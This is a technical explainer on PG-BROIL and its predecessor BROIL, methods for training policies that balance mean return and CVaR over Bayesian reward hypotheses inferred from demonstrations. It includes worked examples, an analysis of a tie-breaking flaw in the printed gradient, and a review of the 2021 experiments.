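# PG-BROIL: policy-gradient Bayesian robust optimization under reward uncertainty

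## Ambiguous demonstrations and the first BROIL method, to 2020

PG-BROIL is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training machines when it is uncertain exactly what people want from them. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and normally assumes that someone has specified the right reward. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm starts with many candidate reward functions, each of which could explain a person's demonstrations, and trains a single policy to do well on average without doing terribly under the worst candidates. The objective comes from BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), a 2020 method that solves small problems exactly, which makes most of the ideas easier to see.

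Suppose a household robot learns by watching a person walk from the sofa to the door, going around some red floor tiles. Later, the robot has to reach the same door from a corner where the person never started, and the short route crosses red tiles. The person may have avoided the tiles because the paint was wet, or because of a mild dislike they would ignore to save ten steps. The colour may also have been irrelevant because the way around was no longer. All three explanations fit the demonstration, but they imply different routes from the corner.

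The standard formal model is a Markov decision process. The robot's *state* is its situation, here the tile it stands on, and an *action* is a move it can make from there. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* r assigns a number to each state and action. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step that precedes it, and v(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r.

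Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its advantage over copying the behaviour is that a reward function also applies in states the demonstrator never visited. However, behaviour rarely determines a unique reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), named this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), lists the usual ways to choose among the candidates, such as maximum-entropy methods, which prefer the least committal reward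 that fits the demonstrations. These methods give the robot one reward function to plan with, but they do not address the chance that it is the wrong one.

Bayesian IRL keeps multiple possible reward functions and assigns them probabilities. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed starting with a prior distribution over reward functions and updating it on each demonstrated action. They modeled the demonstrator as a noisy optimizer who, in state s, picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β represents confidence in the demonstrator's competence. In practice, Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling approximates the updated distribution, called the posterior, with a finite list of reward hypotheses r₁, …, r_N, each with a probability P(rᵢ).

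The same model explains why the red tiles stay ambiguous. Once red is bad enough that going around is clearly better, the demonstrated moves already have a probability close to one, and making red ten times worse barely changes it. The walk is strong evidence against red being highly rewarding but does little to distinguish a mildly bad red from a lethal one, so the relative probability of those two depends mostly on the prior.

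This kind of uncertainty is *epistemic* because it comes from not knowing what the person cares about. Randomness in the environment, such as the chance that a wheel slips on a tile, is *aleatoric*. Most earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning dealt with uncertain dynamics under a known reward. BROIL deals only with epistemic uncertainty. The quantity v(π, r) is already averaged over the slips, so only r remains uncertain.

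### Planning for the average or for the worst

Ramachandran and Amir averaged the hypotheses into one mean reward function and planned for that. They proved that this minimizes the expected shortfall from optimal performance over the posterior. For a fixed policy, the return is a linear function of the rewards, so the average return across hypotheses equals the return under the average reward. Because of this linearity, however, two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if one of them contains a small chance of disaster. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, which discards the rest of the posterior.

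*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a tiny gridworld. The learner is given the reward of every tile but one, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. It is also given one demonstration, which fits both crossing that tile and avoiding it. When Bajgar and colleagues planned for the mean reward, the policy crossed the tile, because the estimated value was 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going round. When they planned for the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the policy went round.

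The older alternative, maxmin, seeks the policy with the highest return under the worst reward function consistent with the data. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, illustrates its appeal with a robot whose designer writes a reward for a training map that has grass and dirt but no lava. When the robot is then used in a map with lava, it treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and plans risk-aversely, so it avoids terrain the designer never considered.

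Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) objected to both approaches in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They argued that planning for the mean or most probable reward ignores risk, which matters in areas such as medicine and driving. Maxmin can be too cautious, since a robot that avoids all unfamiliar red flooring in case it is lava will accomplish little. In their example, a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the carpet can carry on. Maxmin cannot be adjusted to treat the two cases differently, and it does not account for how likely the worst reward function is.

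That last complaint applies only when the probabilities of the rewards are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, defend worst-case planning when the learner has only a set of rewards that fit the feedback. If the true reward lies in that set, the true loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Averaging over made-up probabilities gives no such guarantee. BROIL instead relies on the probabilities P(rᵢ), which allow it to use intermediate degrees of caution.

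### Measuring the bad tail

To be cautious by degrees, BROIL needs a number for how badly things go when they go badly. Suppose the robot in the corner has three hypotheses about red, and its two routes would earn these (invented) returns:

| Red tiles are… | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.80 | 10 | 2 |
| unpleasant | 0.15 | 4 | 2 |
| ruinous | 0.05 | −50 | 2 |

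The shortcut has the higher mean, 6.1 against 2. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the (1 − α)-quantile of the return. With α = 0.9, it is the highest return that the policy reaches or beats with probability at least 0.9. This is 4 for the shortcut, which therefore also has the higher VaR. It would still have the higher VaR if the ruinous case were a loss of 50,000 instead of 50, because VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure the returns within it.

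*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Here the worst tenth consists of the ruinous case, with probability 0.05, and another 0.05 from the unpleasant case. Their values are −50 and 4, so the average is −23. The detour's CVaR is 2, so the detour now ranks higher.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute this without locating the quantile first. They worked with financial losses; for returns, where higher is better, their formula reads

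CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ]

where X is the uncertain return and (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The number σ is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds one, but it also deepens every shortfall below the threshold, and the formula charges for those at a rate of 1/(1 − α). The two effects balance where a share 1 − α of the probability lies below σ, which is the VaR. In the example σ = 4 gives 4 − (0.05 × 54)/0.1 = −23, while σ = 10 gives −29 and σ = −50 gives −50, so the maximum is −23 as before.

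The formula also works for discrete distributions, which matters because a sampled posterior is discrete. The textbook definition, the average of all returns no higher than the VaR, would here average the worst fifth of the probability instead of the worst tenth and give −9.5. The 1999 paper assumed continuous distributions for simplicity, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended the theory to other distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

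One reason to prefer CVaR to VaR is that it is sensitive to the tail. It is also easier to optimize. Finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, whereas CVaR gives a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. CVaR is also *coherent*, meaning that it has the four desirable properties set out in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). VaR lacks one of these, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two merged portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

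BROIL then mixes the mean and the tail. Its soft-robust objective is

λ · E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[v(π, R)]

where R ranges over the reward hypotheses. With λ = 1 it recovers the mean-reward policy of Ramachandran and Amir, and with λ = 0 it looks at the tail alone. Between the robot's two routes, the shortcut wins once λ exceeds about 0.86. Brown and colleagues warn against using λ = 0 by reflex even in dangerous settings, since a car that plans only for improbable events may never merge onto a busy highway.

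### The linear program

Searching over policies directly is awkward, because the return depends on a policy in a tangled way: an action now changes which states come later. BROIL uses a classic trick and searches over *occupancies*. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times, discounted by γ, that the robot takes action a in state s. The return under hypothesis rᵢ is then a plain weighted sum, vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), and the whole problem becomes

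maximize over u ≥ 0 and σ:  λ Σᵢ P(rᵢ) vᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σᵢ P(rᵢ)(σ − vᵢ)₊ / (1 − α) ]

subject to one bookkeeping rule per state: the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states. One extra variable per hypothesis replaces each (·)₊ term, and after that everything is linear. An off-the-shelf solver finds the optimum, and the policy comes back out as the share of visits to s in which the robot takes a.

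The program can use other performance measures in place of vᵢ. The important one is *baseline regret*, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis, so higher is better despite the name. A few walks do not reveal a demonstrator's full policy, so Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's return from how often the walks visit each feature of the environment, such as a tile colour.

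They first tried the method, without demonstrations, on a factory problem where replacing a machine part has a fairly predictable cost and leaving an ageing machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. They used 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior and set α = 0.99. The λ = 1 policy never replaced a part, while the λ = 0 policy always replaced it in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the two states before that. Values of λ in between gave a slightly worse average result but a much thinner tail of bad outcomes.

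### A shortcut through red

In the second experiment, the red-tile problem, Brown and colleagues built a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. One demonstration reaches the exit over white cells only and does not cover the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. They drew 2,000 samples from the Bayesian IRL posterior, set α to 0.95 and computed policies for a range of λ.

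With λ = 1, the policy takes the shortcut, as expected when planning for the mean. Surprisingly, at the cautious extreme of λ = 0, the policy still cuts through a red cell when the measure is plain return. When the measure is baseline regret, it avoids red cells completely at λ = 0 and takes the shortcut only as λ rises.

The explanation lies in which hypotheses count as unfavorable. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 3 for a white cell and 4 for a red cell under one hypothesis, and 1 for white and 9 for red under another. A detour over five white cells returns −15 or −5, and a shortcut over two white cells and one red returns −10 or −11. Judged by the worst return, the shortcut is safer, −11 against −15, because a long path does worst when every step carries a high penalty. Now subtract the return of a demonstrator who also crossed five white cells. The detour scores 0 under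 both hypotheses and the shortcut scores +5 or −6, so the detour has the better worst case. High penalties on white cells lower the demonstrator's return too, so they no longer count against the detour, and the remaining risk comes from departing from what the demonstrator did.

What "risk-averse" means for the red tiles depends on the measure chosen. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match a person's intuition about safe behaviour. In this grid, most people would probably consider the baseline-regret policy safer.

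The return-based policy also differs from the demonstration in one state that the demonstrator did visit. A referee suspected that the planner was indifferent between two actions there. The published paper attributes the difference to the noisy model of the demonstrator. With β = 10, a demonstrated move counts as a mistake under some hypotheses. With a larger β, the policy follows the demonstration everywhere.

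Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two existing algorithms. Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) matches the demonstrator's feature counts, which are the discounted visits to red and to white, and is otherwise as random as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red or wandered away from the exit. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), a maxmin method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, avoided red but did not go directly to the exit, because it also tried to match the demonstrator's counts exactly. This was partly due to how Brown and colleagues adapted LPAL. The original requires advance knowledge of which features are good. They removed that requirement by letting the adversary choose weights of either sign, which means it penalizes every deviation from the demonstrator, even an improvement.

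Both versions of BROIL beat both rivals across the posterior, and the baseline-regret version dominated them on both average performance and CVaR. BROIL maximizes a mix of those two quantities over the same samples, so no other policy could have scored higher on that mix. The comparison shows how far the other policies fall short and how oddly they behave, but not whether caution helps under the person's true reward, because the experiment deliberately leaves that reward unspecified.

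Bajgar and colleagues later ran something closer to that test on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each and returns scaled so that 0 is random and 100 is optimal. Using accurate posterior samples, they compared a policy that maximized CVaR with one that maximized the posterior mean. The CVaR policy raised the average return over the worst tenth of hypotheses from 59.9 to 62.1, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure, and lowered the posterior mean from 112.1 to 107.7. Under the true reward, the CVaR policy scored 75.8 and the mean policy 75.4. On ordinary grids, then, optimizing CVaR made little difference. The differences are larger in layouts like the red-tile grid, where an otherwise attractive route crosses the one feature that the demonstration left unexplained.

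### Why it stopped at small problems

The linear program is fast on small problems. A 60 by 60 grid, with 3,600 states, took about 119 seconds on a laptop. But the program has one variable for every pair of state and action, and a robot arm with six joints, each divided coarsely into 20 positions, has 64 million states even without counting speeds. The bookkeeping rule also contains the probability of every transition, so the designer must know the dynamics in advance. Computing the posterior is another bottleneck, since Bayesian IRL typically has to solve a planning problem repeatedly as it samples.

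One NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) called its experiments "still a bit toy and small-scale", and another wanted to see substantially larger planning problems, even if that required a hand-written distribution over rewards. A third pointed to the number of variables and asked whether the method could work with a parametrized policy, whose size does not grow with the number of states. Brown and colleagues also listed this extension as future work, using policy gradient methods.

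## How PG-BROIL trains a policy: the 2021 algorithm

Javed and colleagues kept BROIL's objective, the mix of mean return and CVaR over the reward hypotheses, but replaced the linear program with a neural network trained by trial and error. The network takes in a state and outputs a probability distribution over actions, including continuous ones such as the torque on a joint. Training doesn't require the transition probabilities as long as the robot or a simulator can run the policy. PG-BROIL loses BROIL's guarantee of finding the best policy, because gradient training improves a policy in small steps and can get stuck at one that no small change improves.

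### Policy gradients

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π_θ for the resulting policy. A *policy gradient* method runs the policy, scores how each action turned out, and changes θ so that actions with good scores become more probable. For a single reward function r, the direction of steepest improvement is

∇v(π_θ, r) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Φ_t ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The factor ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a_t, the action taken at time t, more probable in that state. The factor Φ_t is the score. It can be the total reward from time t onwards, but the usual choice is the *advantage*: the expected return after taking a_t minus the policy's average return from the same state. An action that does no better than usual then scores zero and has no effect on the update. The expectation runs over episodes, so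 a program can estimate it from a batch of recorded episodes without knowing the environment's dynamics.

### One training step

PG-BROIL starts with the hypotheses r₁, …, r_N and their probabilities, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes, called rollouts.
2. Add up the rewards in each rollout under every hypothesis. Averaging over the rollouts gives v₁, …, v_N, the policy's estimated return under each hypothesis.
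3. Find σ*, the threshold of the bad tail. This is the σ that maximizes σ − Σᵢ P(rᵢ)(σ − vᵢ)₊ / (1 − α), the CVaR formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev.
4. Compute a weight w_t for every action in every rollout.
5. Average Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · w_t over the rollouts, move θ a little in that direction, and start again with the new policy.

Step 3 is quick because the program only has to try N candidates for σ. The expression is piecewise linear in σ, with breakpoints at the values vᵢ, so its maximum is at one of those values.

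The weight in step 4 is

w_t = Σᵢ P(rᵢ) · Φ_t^{rᵢ} · ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1[σ* ≥ vᵢ] )

Here Φ_t^{rᵢ} is the score of the action under hypothesis rᵢ. The indicator 1[σ* ≥ vᵢ] is one if the policy's return under rᵢ, vᵢ, is at or below the threshold σ*, and zero otherwise. Each hypothesis is therefore weighted by its probability times λ, and hypotheses in the tail get extra weight.

With λ = 1, the indicator drops out and w_t is the score under the mean reward function, so PG-BROIL reduces to an ordinary policy gradient on that reward. With λ = 0, only the tail term remains, so an action becomes more probable if it scores well under the hypotheses where the current policy does worst. The factor 1/(1 − α) compensates for the small probability of those hypotheses, which would otherwise shrink the update as α approaches one.

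For intermediate λ, each step is also an ordinary policy gradient step on a single weighted combination of the reward hypotheses, because the usual scores are linear in the reward. Unlike in training on the mean reward, the weights can change at every step as hypotheses enter and leave the tail.

The same rollouts can be used for all N hypotheses, because the hypotheses differ only in how they score an episode. In the default settings of Javed and colleagues, a batch has 4,000 environment steps. Scoring it under 20 hypotheses takes 80,000 reward evaluations but no extra environment steps, and running the robot or simulator is often the slow part. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on red tiles, the program can count the features once and get each vᵢ by multiplying the counts by that hypothesis's weights.

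In all but one of their environments, Javed and colleagues used this weight inside Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that makes multiple updates from each batch. Repeated updates risk moving the policy too far from the one that collected the data, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ_t between the new and old probabilities of each recorded action and limits how much the objective can gain from changing them. The standard version maximizes the average of min(ρ_t A_t, g(ε, A_t)), where A_t is the advantage and g(ε, A_t) is (1 + ε)A_t for a positive advantage and (1 − ε)A_t for a negative one. PG-BROIL only replaces A_t with w_t. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more probable than before or a bad action is 20% less probable. The program computes σ* once per batch, before these updates.

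### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a shortcut and a detour, three reward hypotheses, and these (invented) returns:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| r₂ | 0.4 | 8 | 3 |
| r₃ | 0.1 | −40 | 2 |

With α = 0.9, the tail is exactly r₃. The shortcut has a mean of 4.2 and a CVaR of −40, and the detour has a mean of 2.9 and a CVaR of 2. The detour has the higher soft-robust objective for any λ below about 0.97.

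Now suppose λ = 0.5 and the policy currently takes the shortcut. With σ* = −40, only r₃ is in the tail. The weights are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for r₁, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for r₂ and 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5/0.1) = 0.55 for r₃, so r₃ has more than half of the weight despite its probability of 0.1. Under the reward function 0.25r₁ + 0.20r₂ + 0.55r₃, the shortcut returns −17.9 and the detour 2.45, so the update makes the detour more probable.

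### A tail of hypotheses instead of episodes

CVaR policy gradients existed before PG-BROIL, but they addressed unlucky outcomes under a known reward. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived a method that runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst few percent. With a 5% tail, a batch of 100 episodes leaves five to learn from. *Return Capping* (2025) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) both identify discarding most of the data as a source of inefficiency. The discarded episodes include the most successful ones, a problem known as "blindness to success".

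PG-BROIL uses every episode, because its tail consists of reward hypotheses rather than episodes. But at λ = 0, with 20 equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95, it learns from the rewards of only one hypothesis at a time. Like BROIL, it also doesn't protect against occasional very low returns. It treats a policy that returns 10 in 99 episodes and −500 in the hundredth as equal to one that returns 4.9 every time, because both average 4.9.

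The gradients also differ. In the episode-based method, changing the policy alters the probability of each episode but not its return. Tamar and colleagues showed that the method must then subtract the VaR from each return. Applying the standard policy gradient to the worst episodes without this correction gives the wrong direction, and the error can be arbitrarily large. In PG-BROIL, the policy affects the returns vᵢ but not the probabilities P(rᵢ), so the correction is unnecessary and the standard advantage works. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a closely related gradient for uncertain environments, taking the tail over posterior samples of the environment's parameters instead of its rewards.

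### Too much weight at the boundary

The example above assumed σ* = −40, but the formula in step 3 does not single out that value. For the shortcut, σ = −40 gives −40, and σ = 8 gives 8 − (0.1 × 48)/0.1, which is also −40. (The third candidate, σ = 10, gives −48.) Either choice yields the correct CVaR, but they yield different gradients at λ = 0.5:

| Threshold | Weight on r₁ | Weight on r₂ | Weight on r₃ | Sum |
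|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ* = −40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 |
| σ* = 8 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 3 |

Choosing 8 puts r₂'s full probability of 0.4 in the tail, which is supposed to hold only 0.1. The total weight triples, but r₃'s share of it falls from 55% to 18%, so the update focuses less on the disaster. The combined reward function gives the detour an advantage of 10.35 instead of 20.35.

Javed and colleagues do not specify how to break such ties. They note that σ roughly corresponds to the VaR. Under their definition, the VaR of the shortcut is 8, which is the worse choice. A program that takes the first maximum in the list would also select 8, but only because r₂ comes before r₃.

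*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) expresses CVaR as the smallest possible value of Σ qᵢvᵢ, where the weights qᵢ sum to one and no qᵢ exceeds P(rᵢ)/(1 − α). The correct weights are found by giving the worst hypothesis as much weight as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next worst, until the total reaches one. The last hypothesis to receive weight gets only what is left. In the example, r₃ has a cap of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and gets all the weight, which matches the row for σ* = −40.

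Breaking ties downwards would fix this example but not the general problem. With α = 0.85, the tail consists of r₃ and 0.05 of the probability from r₂, and the maximum is at σ = 8 only. The correct tail weights are 0.67 for r₃ and 0.33 for r₂, but the printed indicator gives r₂ a weight of 0.4/0.15 = 2.67, which is eight times too large. A strict inequality, which Javed and colleagues use in one passage of their appendix, would give r₂ a weight of zero.

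The problem comes from a step in the derivation that holds σ* fixed and differentiates the rest. The term (σ* − vᵢ)₊ has a kink where vᵢ = σ*. At the kink, any slope from zero to the full amount is valid for that term alone, but only one makes the tail weights sum to one. Step 3 always picks σ* from among the vᵢ, so at least one hypothesis is at the kink. This is a version of an old problem. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warned in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that definitions of the tail average that agree for continuous distributions can give different values for distributions with jumps.

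How much this matters depends on the number of hypotheses. With 2,000 equally likely samples, as in the BROIL experiments, and α = 0.95, including one hypothesis too many adds only 1% to the tail weight. The 2021 experiments used far fewer samples. For learning from demonstrations, Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior to 20. At α = 0.95, each sample then fills the 5% tail exactly, so the worst and second-worst hypotheses tie at every step, and the tail weights sum to one or two depending on rounding errors or the order of the list.

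The CartPole experiment, in which a simulated cart balances a pole, used seven reward hypotheses and α = 0.95. If these hypotheses are equally likely, the worst one gets a tail weight of (1/7)/0.05, or 2.86, instead of the correct value of 1. A nominal λ of 0.5 then acts like a λ of about 0.26, so the policy is more cautious than it would be with the correct weight.

The 2021 paper does not include these calculations. They apply to the formula as printed, and the code behind the experiments may handle the boundary differently. Even with the error, lowering λ still shifts weight towards bad hypotheses, but the numerical value of λ is hard to interpret. Correcting the error takes only a few lines of code.

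### A smoother measure of risk

Javed and colleagues suspected the indicator of causing trouble for another reason: training sometimes became unstable for λ near zero. As an alternative to CVaR they derived a version based on the *entropic risk measure*, which has no kinks:

ERM = −(1/η) · log Σᵢ P(rᵢ) exp(−η vᵢ)

The parameter η, which they call α, is positive, and a higher value means more caution. The action weight becomes

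w_t = Σᵢ P(rᵢ) · Φ_t^{rᵢ} · ( λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−η vᵢ) / Σⱼ P(rⱼ) exp(−η vⱼ) )

Multiplying the fraction by P(rᵢ) gives softmax weights, which always sum to one and change gradually as the returns change. No hypothesis is ever entirely in or out of the tail, so the boundary problem disappears. For the shortcut in the example, η = 0.01 gives the three hypotheses risk weights of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15, close to their probabilities. With η = 0.1, the weights are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94.

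The disadvantage is that the effect of η depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on these weights as multiplying η by ten, whereas CVaR's tail weights depend only on the order of the returns and the probabilities. Javed and colleagues set η to 0.001 in one environment and to 1 in another.

### Where zero lies, and how long the ruler is

Both risk measures compare returns across reward hypotheses, so they rank a return of −40 under r₃ below a return of 8 under r₂. This assumes that the two reward functions share a scale, and demonstrations provide little basis for that assumption.

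Suppose someone adds 50 to both returns under r₃, so that the shortcut returns 10 and the detour 52. The detour is still better by 42 under r₃. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step has this effect, and no comparison between behaviors can reveal whether the constant is there. Yet the shortcut now has a mean of 9.2 and a CVaR of 8, against 7.9 and 3 for the detour, so it scores higher at every λ. The shortcut's CVaR no longer reflects r₃, the hypothesis under which it is disastrous, because its return there is no longer among its lowest. Planning for the mean reward avoids this problem because the constant raises both means by the same amount.

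This ambiguity can arise in one of the 2021 environments, where a robot collects trash on a floor with white and gray regions and the reward has one weight for being in each region. If every position is either white or gray, adding the same number to both weights changes the reward of every step by the same amount.

Baseline regret, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, removes these constants. If the demonstrator took the detour, the shortcut's regret under r₃ is −40 − 2 = −42 before the change and 10 − 52 = −42 after it. In both cases, the detour scores higher below about 0.97. The constants cancel only if demonstrations and rollouts have equal length. If rollouts last 100 steps and demonstrations 60, a constant of 1 per step leaves a difference of 40.

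PG-BROIL is easy to switch to baseline regret because the demonstrator's return does not depend on θ. That return drops out of the gradient and affects only σ* and the indicator, which now compares σ* with vᵢ minus the demonstrator's return under rᵢ. Javed and colleagues suggest that using the demonstrator's return as a baseline may also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Since the return affects only which reward hypotheses fall in the tail, any such reduction would have to come from selecting the tail more consistently. They derive the baseline-regret version in an appendix but use plain expected return in the main text, so the main version of the algorithm still has the zero-point problem.

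Baseline regret does not remove differences in scale between reward functions. Dividing all rewards under r₃ by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but shrinks the shortcut's loss relative to the detour from 42 to 4.2. With either expected return or baseline regret, the shortcut then scores better than the detour once λ exceeds about 0.45, instead of 0.97.

In practice, a normalization convention sets the scale of the reward weights. Javed and colleagues describe two conventions. In their account of one experiment, the squares of the weights sum to one, and in the appendix, the absolute values sum to one. A hypothesis that depends on a single feature gives it a weight of size 1 under either convention. A hypothesis that depends equally on two features gives each a weight of size 0.71 under the first convention and 0.5 under the second. Returns under the two-feature hypothesis are therefore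 about 41% larger in size with the first convention, while returns under the single-feature hypothesis are the same with both. This can change which of the two hypotheses falls in the tail, even with the same demonstrations.

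## What the 2021 experiments found

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on six simulated tasks. In three, they set the probabilities of the reward functions by hand, which let them check whether training produces the behavior that the objective favors. In the other three, they inferred the probabilities from a few ranked demonstrations.

### Tasks with known probabilities

In the CartPole experiment, the reward at each step was b times the cart's position, instead of the usual reward for keeping a pole upright. Position is zero at the center of the track and negative to the left. The seven hypotheses for b run from −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2, with a mean of −0.4. Each unit to the left therefore adds 0.4 to the reward per step on average, but subtracts 0.2 if b is 0.2. At the center, the reward is zero under every hypothesis.

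As λ fell, CVaR rose and mean return dropped, as intended, but the exact switching point is less certain. The soft-robust objective favors the left side when 0.4λ exceeds 0.2(1 − λ), that is, when λ is above one third. The excess tail weight in the printed gradient moves the switch to about 0.59. At a nominal λ of 0.5, the objective therefore favors the left, but the printed update pushes the cart back to the center.

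In Pointmass Navigation, a point-shaped robot with drag and random noise pushes itself towards a goal. Each step costs the squared distance to the goal, and gray regions lie on the direct route. Javed and colleagues compare them to grass that is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. A step in the gray adds an uncertain amount b:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
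| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean is +5, so the gray is slightly attractive on average. (The printed reward function subtracts b, which would turn the −500 into a huge bonus. The text treats positive b as good, so the minus sign is presumably a slip.)

For high λ, the robot went straight through the gray region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and for low λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside it. With α = 0.96, the tail contains only the −500 hypothesis, so at λ = 0.45 each gray step contributes 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 500, or about −273, to the objective. This contribution stays negative until λ reaches 0.99. Below that, crossing the gray region improves the objective only if the shorter distance raises it by more than the gray steps lower it.

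The policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Since λ = 0 maximizes CVaR alone, exact optimization could not produce this result, so training must have missed the best policy. Javed and colleagues suspect that the indicator function in the gradient is the cause. In Pointmass, the indicator jumps at only one point, and cautious policies operate close to it. The worst hypothesis is −500 for any policy that enters the gray region, but if a whole batch of episodes stays outside, all five hypotheses tie and the printed formula raises the total tail weight from 1.25 to 25.

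The entropic risk measure has no such jump, yet it gave similar results in CartPole, Pointmass and TrashBot, the trash-collecting task. This suggests that the indicator is not the whole explanation. The main difference was in Pointmass, where the entropic version cut through the edge of the gray region at λ = 0 and 0.2, while the CVaR version went around it.

In the third task, Reacher, a two-joint arm must bring its tip to a goal on a table. A red circle on the table adds 2 to the reward per step with probability 0.8, subtracts 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The arm entered the circle in fewer episodes as λ fell.

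Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect when α was 0.8 or lower. They do not name the task, and the finding is hard to reconcile with Pointmass. At α = 0.8, the worst fifth of the Pointmass reward distribution still averages −135 per gray step, so a low λ should keep the robot out of the gray region.

Javed and colleagues designed these three tasks to have a recognizable cautious solution. Luo and Delage also modified their test environments to make the risk-averse policy easy to identify, and they describe designing realistic environments as a research problem in itself.

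### From preferences to probabilities

For the demonstration tasks, the reward hypotheses came from Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation). Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed it to avoid the repeated planning that makes Bayesian IRL slow. It needs pairs of demonstrations and a judgment of which one in each pair is better. Under a reward function with feature weights w, the probability of preferring demonstration j to demonstration i is

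P(j over i | w) = exp(β w·Φⱼ) / ( exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ) )

where Φ holds a demonstration's feature totals, such as its number of steps in a gray region, and w·Φ is its return. As before, β expresses confidence in the feedback. With β = 1, a reward function that gives both demonstrations the same return assigns the stated preference a probability of 0.5. One that puts the preferred demonstration ahead by 2 assigns it 0.88. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs, and by the prior, gives the posterior up to a constant, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from it.

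This calculation doesn't require a policy. The program adds up the features once, and then testing a new w takes a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples using 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed over ten hours of reinforcement learning to draw one sample in the same Atari games.

Brown and colleagues' own tests show that the tail of such a posterior can expose a bad policy but can also mislead. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that never acts had a predicted mean return of 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, although its true score was zero. Its 5% quantile of −1,557 revealed the problem. In Breakout, however, a policy with a true average score of 401 had a 5% quantile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had +1, so a cautious optimizer could have chosen the idle policy.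 The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about play as good as the stronger policy's. Adding one ranked episode from each policy raised the stronger policy's quantile to 289 and lowered the idle one's to −13.5.

Brown and colleagues learned 64 features from screen images. Javed and colleagues instead chose two or three features per task by hand. They ran the sampler for 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and reduced the rest to 20 hypotheses.

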